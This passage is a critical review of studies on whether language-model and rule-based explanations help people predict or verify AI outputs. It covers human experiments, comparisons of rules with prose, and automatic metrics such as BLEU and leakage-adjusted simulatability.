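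One starter question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. GPT-4 answered no, because the statuettes have the wrong shape and weight and the game would damage them. The follow-up question was what would happen if someone modified the Oscars to match the size, shape and weight of real pins. GPT-4's explanation supports conflicting answers to the follow-up, because the modification removes the problem of shape and weight but the ball could still damage the Oscars.

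Hong and Roth suspected that results would depend on how researchers write the follow-up questions, so they compared seven methods. Three used language models to write the questions. The other four made controlled edits, based on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of what people expect from each other in conversation. The edits changed a premise, added context, replaced a word ("car" with "sports car") or changed a quantity ("all birds" to "some birds"). Each method supplied 100 questions.

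| Follow-up questions | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| By GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| By GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| By Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Changed premise | 36% | 40% |
| Added context | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced word | 76% | 80% |
| Changed quantity | 82% | 84% |
| All | 61.4% | 63.4% |

People's overall accuracy at predicting the model rose by only 2 percentage points, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. If the bank's paragraph had this effect, its customers would be more confident about what the bank will do next time, but about as likely to be wrong as before.

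Even the 2-point gain is doubtful, because a rough 95% range, treating the two phases as separate samples, runs from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7. Pairing each person's guesses could narrow the range, but that requires the individual answers. For a single type of question, with 100 predictions in each phase, the margin is at least about plus or minus 11 points, so the 6-point gain for added context could easily be due to chance. Because the explanations always came in the second phase, some of the gain in accuracy or confidence may also come from practice. No group repeated the task without explanations to rule this out.

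Hong and Roth conclude that explanations consistently improve prediction for both people and language models. For people, "consistently" is too strong, since their predictions did not improve on two of the seven question types.

The volunteers' notes suggest when an explanation helps. Some volunteers found a criterion in the explanation that they could apply to the new question. For example, one read that American programmes provide free or cheaper school lunches to *eligible* students, and inferred that few students are guaranteed a lunch. Others had already guessed correctly by assuming that GPT-4 would answer a similar question the same way, so the explanation could only confirm their guess.

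When the follow-up question changed a condition, the explanation often didn't cover the change. One volunteer could not tell whether a dealer could still buy a Boeing 737-800, because the explanation included the phrase "if all conditions align" and the conditions had changed. This may be why accuracy on changed premises stayed below the 50% expected from guessing.

Explanations also misled some people who had been right before reading them. One explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this as a sign that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this as an example of a detail that sounds relevant but doesn't determine the model's answer.

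The experiment also used language models as judges, on a much larger set of questions and with explanations from three models. These judges' gains look far bigger than people's. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for the weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and by about 15 for the stronger one, GPT-4.1. However, the judges could decline to guess, and the scoring counted every refusal as a mistake, so a judge could improve its score a lot just by guessing more often.

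The weaker judge's results for GPT-4's chain-of-thought explanations, on follow-up questions that GPT-4 had written, show how much this matters:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the judge answered | 56.6% | 91.4% |
| Accuracy on those questions | 84.3% | 88.2% |
| Accuracy on all questions | 47.6% | 80.7% |

The last row rises by 33 points, but the judge would have gained about 29 just by answering more questions with the same accuracy. The judge could decline to answer, whereas people had to guess when unsure. If the judge had tossed a coin whenever it declined, its accuracy would have risen from about 69% to 85%, a gain of 16 points. That is still much more than people gained, although they saw only a subset of the questions.

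Explanations also made the judges less likely to repeat the model's first answer. When GPT-4's first answer was wrong and another model had written the follow-up question, explanations reduced this tendency by 20 to 30 points. Hong and Roth did not report the same measure for people.

On the questions that both had seen, judges and people gave the same answer 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them, while random guessing would produce 50% agreement. The gains of 0.30 and 0.15 therefore don't estimate how much explanations help people, and determining how well language models can stand in for human readers requires separate evidence.

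### Deciding whether an answer is right

People who ask a language model for help, such as a student with a physics problem, usually want to know whether to believe the answer rather than to predict what the model will say. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether explanations help with that decision.

The participants were high-school graduates, who were given problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. They knew enough mathematics, physics and chemistry to follow an explanation, but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each participant saw eight problems. Four were the same for everyone, and the other four were chosen at random from a larger set. The problems came with answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants earned $3, plus 25 cents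 for each answer they correctly accepted or rejected.

The study assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- **Answer only:** no explanation.
- **Reasoning trace:** the full text that DeepSeek R1 wrote before answering.
- **Summary:** a shorter version of that text, written by GPT-4o mini.
- **Arguments for:** a justification of the answer, written afterwards by DeepSeek V3.
- **Arguments for and against:** reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong.

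Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

$$\text{false trust} = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all answers accepted}}.$$

According to the abstract, reasoning traces and one-sided justifications are "persuasive but not informative", and only arguments for and against improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The introduction adds that traces and justifications significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. The results don't support these claims:

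| Condition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 | 41.9% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 | 43.6% |
| Arguments for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 | 43.9% |
| For and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 | 40.9% |

False trust was highest among people who saw only the answer. Palod and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and attribute it to the participants' limited knowledge. But that group was the baseline, so every kind of explanation lowered false trust.

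False trust fell even where people accepted about as many wrong answers as before, because they accepted more right ones. With reasoning traces, people would accept 75 of 100 right answers and 54 of 100 wrong ones, so 54 of the 129 accepted answers (41.9%) would be wrong. False trust alone therefore can't show whether an explanation leads people into mistakes. The acceptance rate for wrong answers is a better measure. It hardly changed with reasoning traces, rose by about 4 percentage points with one-sided justifications, and fell by about 7 with arguments for and against.

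Traces and summaries helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, so the claim that only the two-sided arguments did is also false. With both traces and two-sided arguments, the acceptance rate was 21 percentage points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and overall accuracy was 60.4%. With summaries, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than with the answer alone.

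Palod and colleagues report one combined score on which two-sided arguments come out ahead. It is called $F_{0.5}$, and it counts precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) more heavily than recall (the share of right answers that people accept):

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{0.25 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

The paper reports scores of 0.606 for two-sided arguments and 0.589 for traces, but the precision (57.9%) and recall (76.0%) it reports for traces give 0.608. The other four scores match the formula, so 0.589 is probably an error and the two conditions are effectively tied.

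The samples are too small to settle much, so these results don't show that traces are safe. With 25 people judging four wrong answers each, every condition yields about 100 judgements. The 95% margin of error on the difference between two conditions is then about 14 percentage points either way. One-sided justifications might have changed acceptance of wrong answers by anywhere from −10 to +18 points, and two-sided arguments by anywhere from −21 to +7. Reliably detecting a true difference of 4 points would take about 2,700 judgements per condition, or nearly 700 people.

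The clearest effect is that people accepted right answers about 14 points more often when they saw traces or one-sided justifications than when they saw the answer alone. This difference is just outside the margin of error. But the calculation treats each person's four judgements as independent, which they aren't, so the true margin is probably wider. Palod and colleagues report neither margins nor significance tests for these results.

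The arguments against an answer were not always good. In one problem, DeepSeek R1 had correctly evaluated an integral. The case against its answer included a warning that someone who computed one part as −1 instead of 1 would get a different option. A similar warning could be made about almost any calculation, and it identifies no error in this one. Two-sided arguments may work partly by making people more careful, and a larger study could test that by attaching the same general warning to every answer.

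Explanations seemed to help only people who didn't already know the answer. Among those who said they might solve the problem given more time, accuracy was 47.4% with the answer alone and 52% to 64% with an explanation, highest for two-sided arguments. Among those who said they couldn't solve it, accuracy was 46.7% with the answer alone and 51% to 59% with an explanation, highest for traces. Those who said they knew the answer immediately were most accurate (80.0%) when they saw no explanation. These differences are only suggestive, because splitting the conditions this way leaves even fewer judgements in each group.

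After each problem, participants also said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided justifications, 72.4% of the two-sided arguments, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the traces. The one-sided justifications got the highest rating even though a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote them. It was given only the problem and DeepSeek R1's answer, without R1's reasoning.

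People were also more likely to accept an answer when they rated its trace helpful (86.7%) than when they did not (35.6%). However, their judgements were less accurate when they found the trace helpful (55.8%) than when they found it unhelpful (66.7%). They rated the trace after judging the answer, so a helpful trace might have persuaded them, or they might have called it helpful because they already believed the answer.

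### Good explanations of wrong answers

In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024), 136 participants read short passages, each with a question and a proposed answer. Unlike most participants in the exam study, they could check the answer, using the passage. Each participant saw eight answers, four of them wrong, but didn't know the proportion. The explanation always supported the answer, even when the answer was wrong.

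In one task, the passage said that Genghis Khan received the title Khagan after his death and was posthumously declared the founder of the Yuan dynasty. The model was asked which title he was given posthumously and answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty". A hurried reader who finds those words in the passage could easily accept the answer.

Across all conditions, people accepted 515 of the 544 right answers. They also accepted 261 of the 544 wrong ones (48%), even though they could see the evidence. These totals include people who saw highlighted passages and people who saw no explanation, so they don't measure the effect of generated text.

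For that, Pafla and colleagues compared four groups of 15 people, who made 120 judgements per group:

| Explanation | Correct judgements out of 120 |
|---|---|
| None | 87 |
| By ChatGPT | 81 |
| By people, with clarification or contrast | 92 |
| Sentence copied or paraphrased from the passage | 81 |

The differences are not statistically significant (p = 0.33), so this experiment shows only that ChatGPT's explanations didn't produce a large benefit, not that they do harm. The higher score for human-written explanations may also be due to mistakes that were easier to spot. The wrong answers in that group came from people who had misunderstood the passage, while those in the ChatGPT group came from the model.

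ChatGPT's explanations weren't based on how the model worked either. BERT produced the answers, and ChatGPT received the passage, the question and BERT's answer and was told to explain why the answer was correct. The bank would be doing the same if it asked a chatbot to justify each refusal without telling it how the loan model works.

Pafla and colleagues describe a dilemma. A clear, credible explanation is welcome when the answer is right, but it also makes a wrong answer harder to reject. A clumsy explanation of a wrong answer may help readers by making them suspicious. Similarly, in the experiment with slightly wrong insulin advice, people who saw structured explanations, either rules or examples, followed the advice more often whether or not it was right.

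The ratings fit this account. People who trusted the system more made fewer correct judgements (a correlation of −0.38), and so did people who found the explanations more helpful (−0.26) or more satisfying (−0.25). However, the design makes this pattern likely, because when half of the answers are wrong and people already accept nearly all of the right ones, more suspicious people will score better. If the system had been right 95% of the time, the most trusting participants might have scored best.

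## Studies that compare structured and free-form explanations directly

The volunteers who used GPT-4's explanations to predict GPT-4 faced a different system and different questions from the people who used rules to predict a mushroom classifier. The two groups' scores are therefore poor evidence about which kind of explanation works better. A direct comparison gives both kinds to similar people for the same task. Several studies do this, but in most of them the explanations differ in more than form.

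### Decision trees, sentences and feature scores

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared seven kinds of explanation with one another and with no explanation among 286 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants read a few lines about an imaginary person and answered a multiple-choice question about what that person would prefer or do. A virtual agent suggested an answer, which was wrong for 5 of the 14 main questions. Each participant saw only one kind of explanation. One kind was a decision tree, shown as a flow chart with three true-or-false checks. Another was "templated language", a sentence naming the most relevant feature of the question.

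Participants then rated 30 statements, such as "I understood the agent's reasoning", from 1 to 7, so totals could range from 30 to 210:

| Explanation | Rated explainability | Rated trust |
|---|---|---|
| What would have changed the answer | 177 | 64.7 |
| Similar earlier cases | 172 | 66.2 |
| Sentence naming the main feature | 170 | 63.5 |
| Importance score for each feature | 167 | 61.8 |
| Share of experts choosing each answer | 166 | 60.5 |
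| Decision tree | 164 | 61.0 |
| None | 158 | 63.1 |
| Probability of each answer | 145 | 61.3 |

Ratings of the decision tree and the sentence did not differ significantly. If each condition had about 36 people, the 95% margin of error on the 6-point gap between them is about 13 points, so the sentence could still have a real advantage. Ratings of the tree varied almost twice as much between people as ratings of the sentence, perhaps because flow charts suit some readers much better than others. The kind of explanation had no significant effect on trust, accuracy, speed or how often people followed the agent's advice.

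The tree also contained three checks while the sentence named one feature, so the two explanations differed in content as well as form. Another comparison comes closer to testing form alone. One group saw a table with the probability of each answer, and another read a sentence with the percentage of experts who had chosen it. The sentence scored 21 points higher (p = 0.025). However, it credited the numbers to experts, and readers may find a vote among experts easier to grasp than a model's probabilities.

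Silva and colleagues wrote all the explanations themselves, without a working model. When the agent suggested a wrong answer, the explanation supported it. The study therefore measures how people perceive explanations and whether explanations help them answer common-sense questions, but not whether explanations help them predict what a system will do.

Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, compared rules with feature scores. Neither is free-form, but the study shows how easily a comparison of forms can turn into a comparison of something else. The task model sorted film reviews into positive and negative. Two of the four explanations described the whole model, and the other two covered a single review or a group of similar ones. The study asked 42 people to rate their satisfaction with each explanation from 1 to 5 and choose the one they trusted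 most, which produced 39 valid choices:

| | Whole model | One review or similar reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Feature scores | Logistic regression: satisfaction 3.04, chosen by 27 | LIME: satisfaction 2.55, chosen by 2 |
| Rules | Decision tree: satisfaction 2.96, chosen by 9 | Anchors: satisfaction 2.62, chosen by 1 |

Satisfaction seems to have depended on the scope of the explanation, not its form. It averaged about 2.8 for both rules and feature scores, but 3.0 for explanations of the whole model and about 2.6 for the others. Scope also mattered for trust, since 36 of the 39 people chose an explanation of the whole model. Some said they chose it because its words were "really related to the movie", which is a judgement of plausibility.

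The participants also classified reviews themselves, with and without explanations. Rules shortened their response times more than feature scores did, and anchors shortened them most. Cesarini and colleagues call this reduction usefulness, but they don't report whether the faster answers were correct. The decision-tree rules ended with an instruction to choose "positive" or "negative", so people could save time by copying that answer.

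The paper's claim that feature scores have higher fidelity than rules needs similar caution. The logistic regression agreed with the task model on 99% to 100% of reviews, and the decision tree on 76% to 88%. But the task model was linear, meaning it gave each word a weight and added up the weights, as logistic regression does. The tree had only 20 rules to imitate it with. The ranking might reverse for a task model made of rules.

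### Templates against generated text

A fixed template and a language model can both put the same explanation into words. Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, took questions that users had asked an earlier system about predictions of loan approval and diabetes risk. That system had answered from templates. GPT-4o wrote 20 alternative answers from the same underlying explanations, with instructions not to invent anything. Nine experts in AI and 11 lay readers rated both versions from 1 to 5, though not everyone rated every answer:

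| | Experts: template | Experts: generated | Lay readers: template | Lay readers: generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 3.50 | 4.57 | 2.96 | 4.33 |
| Plausibility | 3.74 | 4.49 | 3.29 | 4.26 |
| Usefulness | 2.94 | 4.19 | 2.49 | 3.94 |
| Factual correctness | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |

Both groups found the generated answers more coherent, plausible and useful, but the experts found them less accurate. Lay readers rated them only slightly more accurate, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.42), although the abstract says that lay readers found them more accurate.

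Much of the experts' criticism concerned SHAP explanations, which score how much each feature raised or lowered a prediction. On average, the experts rated the accuracy of these answers 4.55 for templates and 2.35 for generated text. The original system had flipped the bars in its SHAP charts so that positive bars always pointed towards a good outcome. GPT-4o was told this but sometimes still read them the usual way round. A bank's chatbot that made this mistake could tell an applicant that her long employment had counted against her. Without the SHAP answers, the gap between the experts' accuracy ratings for templates and generated text shrinks from 0.72 to 0.44 points. The gap disappears for answers that pass on written background knowledge, which GPT-4o only had to rephrase.

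Individual accuracy ratings were very unreliable. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, agreement was 0.018 among experts and 0.036 among lay readers, even though Feustel and colleagues used only the three raters in each group who agreed most. In their significance tests, they also treated about 125 expert ratings per version as independent, although these came from only a few people. The templates were sometimes technical and clumsily worded, so the higher usefulness ratings may partly reflect better writing.

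In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth measured prediction instead of asking for ratings, but with a language model, GPT-5-mini, as the reader. Whether such a reader can replace a person is a separate question. Besides the sentence template and its smoother rewording, they tested other templates and explanations that the task models wrote themselves. The table gives the gain in exact matches, in percentage points, over 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about one Wikipedia passage:

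| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template with the most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Template with that sentence and its key words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Template with the most influential words only | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Fluent rewrite of the evidence | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Chain-of-thought explanation | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

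The first three rows all use fixed templates, but their gains range from below zero to almost 17 points, so form alone can't explain the results. Adding the key words to the influential sentence reduced the gain, but adding two more influential sentences raised the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points. The gains from free-form explanations also vary widely. Chain-of-thought explanations helped about five to seven times as much as post-hoc ones.

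A large gain doesn't necessarily mean the explanation reveals how a particular model works. Hong and Roth gave the reader one model's chain of thought and asked it to predict a different model's answers. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average, so about three-quarters of the gain was not specific to Llama.

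In one of their examples, the follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The reader first guessed 1890. After seeing in the chain of thought that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, the reader correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. That fact about the passage would help someone predict any model that reads carefully. Similarly, a bank's explanation that people with missed payments often default would help predict most lenders' decisions, even if it revealed nothing specific about that bank's model.

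The main pattern held when Hong and Roth used DeepSeek-R1 as the reader for Llama's explanations. Chain-of-thought explanations raised exact matches by 17.9 points, compared with 0.6 for the fluent rewrite. All the questions came from one dataset and had short answers in a passage, so the figures may not apply to a loan model or to open-ended writing.

### Generated text beside charts and numbers

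Generated text can also accompany a structured explanation. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven charts explaining predictions such as credit risk and product defects. Everyone saw each chart once alone and once with a text about it by GPT-5.6 Sol. The text raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" by 0.35 points and trust in the prediction by 0.26, both on five-point scales. The gains were about the same among the 75 participants who passed all the attention checks. An earlier study of 63 people, using texts by GPT-4o, found slightly larger gains.

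Truss and colleagues didn't test whether people understood the models any better. This matters because the volunteers who predicted GPT-4's answers became much more confident after reading its explanations but hardly more accurate. The texts also contained information that the charts did not. For a heatmap of a faulty circuit board, the text added that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. Learning that could reasonably make a reader trust the system more without helping them understand the heatmap. This chart had the largest gain in perceived understanding, at 0.53 points.

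Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021), in *The Who in Explainable AI*, compared text with bare numbers. Participants watched three robots cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch supplies. The robots made identical moves but commented on them differently:

- **Justification:** a generated sentence giving a reason for each move.
- **Action:** a plain statement such as "I will move right".
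- **Numbers:** the values the program had calculated for the possible moves, without labels to show what they meant.

The participants were 96 students taking an AI course and 53 people with no background in AI. They ranked the robots on how understandable, intelligent and friendly each one seemed, how much confidence they had in it, and whether they would give it another chance after a failure. Overall, the robot with justifications came first and the one with numbers last. The students ranked the justifications above the plain statements on all five questions. For the people without an AI background, this difference was significant only for friendliness, so a stated reason may have mattered less to them than plain language.

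The students also rated the robot with numbers as more intelligent than the one with plain statements (p = 0.011), though nobody had told them what the numbers meant. Ehsan and colleagues call this unwarranted faith in numbers, and found that both groups had it, but for different reasons.

These rankings don't measure faithfulness. All three robots chose the move with the highest value, so only the numbers showed what the decision was based on. The system that wrote the justifications was designed to produce plausible reasons, like those a person might give for the same move. Participants therefore ranked the plausible justifications first and the faithful numbers last, although the researchers had made the numbers almost impossible to read. The numbers might have ranked higher with labels.

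### A rule or generated text for the same model

*Explaining Tree Model Decisions in Natural Language for Network Intrusion Detection* (2023) compares rule-based explanations with text generated by a language model. Both explained the decisions of a decision tree that looks for attacks on computer networks. People who received the generated text scored 39.5% higher on a quiz than those who received the rule-based explanation. They also gave high ratings 15% more often for readability and nearly 100% more often for overall quality.

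This is the most direct evidence that generated text can help people more than rules. It goes against the impression from the alien experiments' pilot studies that rules were easier to follow than paragraphs. But people also gave the text high ratings for its use of background knowledge 70% more often. Rules about network traffic are full of technical terms, and readers who don't know those terms can't make much use of the rules' conditions. The text may have helped because it explained the terms. If so, a rule with a short glossary might have helped as much.

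The paper also concludes that its quiz correlates strongly with people's preferences. This is weak support for the quiz, because with only two kinds of explanation, the same one would score higher on both the quiz and the ratings half the time by chance. A high rating also would not show that the language model had kept all of the tree's conditions intact.

*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested visual, rule-based and ordinary-language explanations of Bayesian optimisation, a method that searches for good settings by learning from a few trials, with 213 people. Trust was higher with an explanation than without one, but did not differ significantly between the three formats (p = 0.26). Format accounted for about 1% of the variation in ranked trust scores, so any difference in trust was probably small. However, people can trust two explanations equally and still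 be able to use one better than the other.

An earlier web survey, *An Exploratory Study on the Benefits of using Natural Language*, reported encouraging results from adding text to a rule-based system that classifies leaves. An expert wrote the text, so the survey doesn't show whether text from a language model would have worked as well.

### A design that would isolate form

To find out whether format matters, an experiment has to keep everything else the same. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) partly does this for predictions of health risk. It calculates the importance of each feature by SHAP and by a simpler method called occlusion, then presents the SHAP results as a chart and the occlusion results as either a chart or text. Comparing the two occlusion versions shows the effect of format, and comparing the two charts shows the effect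 of content. Participants also have to pick the correct meaning of a percentage from four descriptions, so the study doesn't have to rely on their own view of how well they understood. But it has no text version of SHAP, so it can't show whether text suits one method better than the other.

With rules and free-form text, keeping the content the same creates a further problem. If a paragraph gives exactly the same conditions and result as a rule, it is the same rule in a different layout. If it is vaguer, any difference in how well people do may come from the vagueness. The experiment therefore needs exact and vague versions in both layouts:

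| | Exact conditions | Vague conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | If yearly income is below $30,000 and time in the current job is under two years, the model refuses the loan. | If income is low and time in the current job is short, the model refuses the loan. |
| Prose | The model turns down people who earn less than $30,000 a year and have spent under two years in their current job. | The model turns down people who earn little and have not been in their current job for long. |

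The two texts in each column differ in length by only one word. The experiment could then run as follows:

1. The researchers extract about 30 rules from one model and test each against the model, so that the results don't depend on a single rule.
2. A language model rewrites each rule as prose without adding anything. Two people who haven't seen the rule try to reconstruct it from the prose, and the researchers discard any exact version that they reconstruct wrongly.
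3. Each participant is randomly assigned one of the four versions or no explanation. Everyone receives the same information about where the text came from.
4. With the text in view, participants predict the model's decisions on ten new applicants, including some whom the rule doesn't cover. They must always guess and state their confidence, so no group can gain simply by answering more often.

Rewriting rules in words requires care. *Rule2Text* (2025) used three language models to put rules about relationships in databases into words. Human evaluations of accuracy and clarity were encouraging, but complex rules remained difficult. If researchers discard many complex rules because they are hard to put into words, their results will apply mainly to simple ones.

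Suppose people correctly predict 80% of the decisions with the exact rule, 78% with the exact prose, 65% with the vague rule and 66% with the vague prose. On average, accuracy is half a point lower with prose than with rules, and 13.5 points lower with vague explanations than with exact ones. Researchers who compared only the exact rule with the vague prose would find a 14-point advantage for the rule and might attribute it to the rule's form.

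A study would need about 1,250 independent predictions per layout to reliably detect a true difference of 5 percentage points between layouts, such as 75% against 70%. But one person's predictions tend to resemble each other, and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them would raise the number to about 2,400. At 10 predictions per person, the study would need 240 people per layout, or 120 for each of the four versions, plus another 120 who see no explanation.

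The same design could test whether one layout makes people trust a false explanation more. The researchers would change the income limit in some of the exact texts to a wrong figure, show participants a few of the model's real decisions, and ask whether the text fits those decisions. To study the effect of an explanation's source, they could add the model's own explanation of its decisions, also written both as a rule and as prose.

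## Automatic stand-ins for human readers

An experiment that compares rules with prose for a single model can need 600 participants. Comparing six explanation methods on five models would take thirty such experiments, more than a researcher can recruit for, so many studies replace the human reader with a program. Some programs score how closely an explanation resembles a good one. Others, called simulators, use the explanation to predict what the task model will do.

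### Scoring the wording

BLEU, a score from machine translation, counts the words and short phrases that a text shares with a reference text written by a person. ROUGE and METEOR work similarly. BERTScore and BLEURT use a language model to compare meanings, so a paraphrase can also score well.

Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021), in *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations*, tested how well automatic scores match people's ratings. They showed 85 people three small diagrams of causes and effects, including one in which a burglary or an earthquake sets off an alarm, and asked them to explain each diagram in words. Another 56 people rated the explanations from 1 to 7 for informativeness and clarity. Explanations with top marks for both served as the references.

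BLEURT came closest to the ratings, with correlations of 0.39 for informativeness and 0.34 for clarity. BERTScore's were slightly lower, and those for the versions of BLEU ranged from 0.10 to 0.33. Part of the shortfall comes from the raters, whose agreement was only 0.38 for informativeness and 0.32 for clarity, where 1 is perfect. The researchers had already dropped the explanations that split the raters most evenly, which should have made the ratings easier to match.

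BLEU can score a bad explanation above a good one, as two explanations of the same diagram show. One participant wrote that the harvest and available subsidies dictate the cost of a product, and that the cost decides whether anyone buys it. Raters gave this explanation 7 for both qualities. Another participant wrote "The harvest and subsidy contribute to the cost, cost then buys??" and got 2 and 1.5. The version of BLEU that counts single words gave the good explanation 0.18 and the bad one 0.28. BERTScore gave both 0.20, and only BLEURT scored the good one clearly higher (0.51 against 0.30).

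Even a metric that matched the ratings perfectly would measure only plausibility. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, point out that comparison with a reference text can also reward the wrong explanation. Suppose the right answer is A, but the model answers B. The human reference argues for A, so a generated text that argues for A scores better than one that explains why the model chose B. Similarly, if a loan officer wrote the bank's reference letters and mentioned income, the score would favour letters about income even if the model had used only recent credit applications.

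Usually there is no reference at all, as Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, observe. Some scores don't need one. Perplexity measures how surprising a language model finds a text, with lower values supposedly indicating better writing, and simple counts measure the variety of words or the share of verbs and connectives. To show how little these prove, Cedro and Martens wrote a deliberately empty explanation, with phrases such as "the outcome is what it is, because the model made a prediction". They also had a connected account of a real credit prediction and a plain list of the features behind it:

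| | Plain list | Connected account | Empty text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4.65 | 15.10 | 17.37 |
| Share of distinct word pairs | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Share of distinct words | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Share of verbs | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Share of connectives | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

The empty text beats the connected account on three of the five scores, and perplexity favours the repetitive list.

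Cedro and Martens propose seven new metrics for how well a text holds together as a story. One, the fluency-diversity rate, squares the share of distinct word pairs and divides it by the logarithm of the perplexity:

$$\text{FDR} = \frac{(\text{Dist}_2)^2}{\ln(\text{PPL})}.$$

This metric gives the list 0.25 and the connected account 0.31. But the formula also gives 0.31 for the empty text's own figures, so the metric doesn't separate the empty text from the real account either. Another metric, which is harder to fake, measures how much less predictable the text becomes when its sentences are shuffled.

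None of the seven metrics compares the text with the task model. The paper includes two generated texts that explain the same prediction from the same feature scores but disagree about whether a credit applicant's age of 22 raises or lowers her predicted risk. At least one of them is wrong, and a metric based only on the wording cannot show which. Cedro and Martens also acknowledge that they have not tested the metrics on people at scale.

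### Simulators and leaked answers

A simulator at least has to use the explanation to make predictions. As in counterfactual simulation, the explanation's score is how much it improves those predictions. GPT-5-mini was the simulator in the comparison where sentence templates beat fluent rewrites of the same evidence.

The improvement can be spurious if the explanation reveals the answer, as the opening words of the bank's paragraph do. Hase and colleagues call this label leakage. To detect it, they have the simulator predict again from the explanation alone, and they count the explanation as leaking if that prediction is right.

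Their leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) score computes the improvement separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and then averages the two results with equal weight. Let $c_i(x,e)$ be 1 if the simulator is right about case $i$ when it sees the input and the explanation, and 0 otherwise, and let $c_i(x)$ be the same for the input alone. If $G_1$ is the group of $n_1$ leaking cases and $G_0$ the group of $n_0$ others, then

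$$\text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in G_k}\big(c_i(x,e) - c_i(x)\big), \qquad \text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1\right).$$

Suppose the bank tries two styles of letter on 100 applications each. Blunt letters usually state the outcome, and careful letters usually discuss only the reasons:

| Letters | Group | Cases | Right without letter | Right with letter | Gain (points) |
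|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | Leaking | 80 | 48 | 76 | +35 |
| | Not leaking | 20 | 12 | 11 | −5 |
| | **All** | **100** | **60** | **87** | **+27** |
| Careful | Leaking | 30 | 18 | 27 | +30 |
| | Not leaking | 70 | 42 | 49 | +10 |
| | **All** | **100** | **60** | **76** | **+16** |

The blunt letters have a higher raw gain than the careful letters, 27 points compared with 16. But the blunt letters have a lower LAS, (35 − 5) / 2 = 15, compared with (30 + 10) / 2 = 20 for the careful letters.

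Hase and colleagues found a reversal like this in real data. On common-sense questions, a simulator predicted 92.3% of one model's answers when given the model's explanations, and 90.1% of people's answers when given theirs. But the LAS score was −1.3 for the model's explanations and 14.7 for people's. BLEU did not correlate with LAS.

The adjustment reduces the effect of leakage but doesn't remove it. In the leaking group, the simulator can get the answer from the explanation alone, so it will nearly always be right when it also sees the input. The gain in that group therefore depends mostly on how many cases the simulator got wrong without the explanation. All 35 points for the blunt letters could come from reading the outcome. Using only non-leaking explanations would give a cleaner measure, but there may be very few. Hase and colleagues estimate that 85% of people's explanations leaked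 on the common-sense questions, and 97% on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. They don't treat leakage as a fault, since a good reason often makes the conclusion obvious.

Asking people to rate the explanations doesn't solve the problem. Crowd workers' ratings did not track LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the simulator could get the answer from the explanation alone.

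### ConSim

Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, deal with leaked answers by showing explanations only while the simulator is learning about the task model. Their task models sort texts into classes, for example short biographies by profession. The explanations list "concepts", which are patterns of activity inside the model, rather than giving rules or paragraphs. Each concept comes with the words that trigger it and its importance for each class. The words for one concept were "nurses", "nurse", "nursing", "emergency" and "obstetrics".

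The test has three phases:

1. **Initial phase:** the simulator reads a description of the task and, in some versions, an explanation of the model as a whole.
2. **Learning phase:** it sees 20 texts with the task model's answers, sometimes with an explanation of each answer. Some versions skip this phase.
3. **Evaluation phase:** it predicts the task model's answers to 20 new texts, without explanations.

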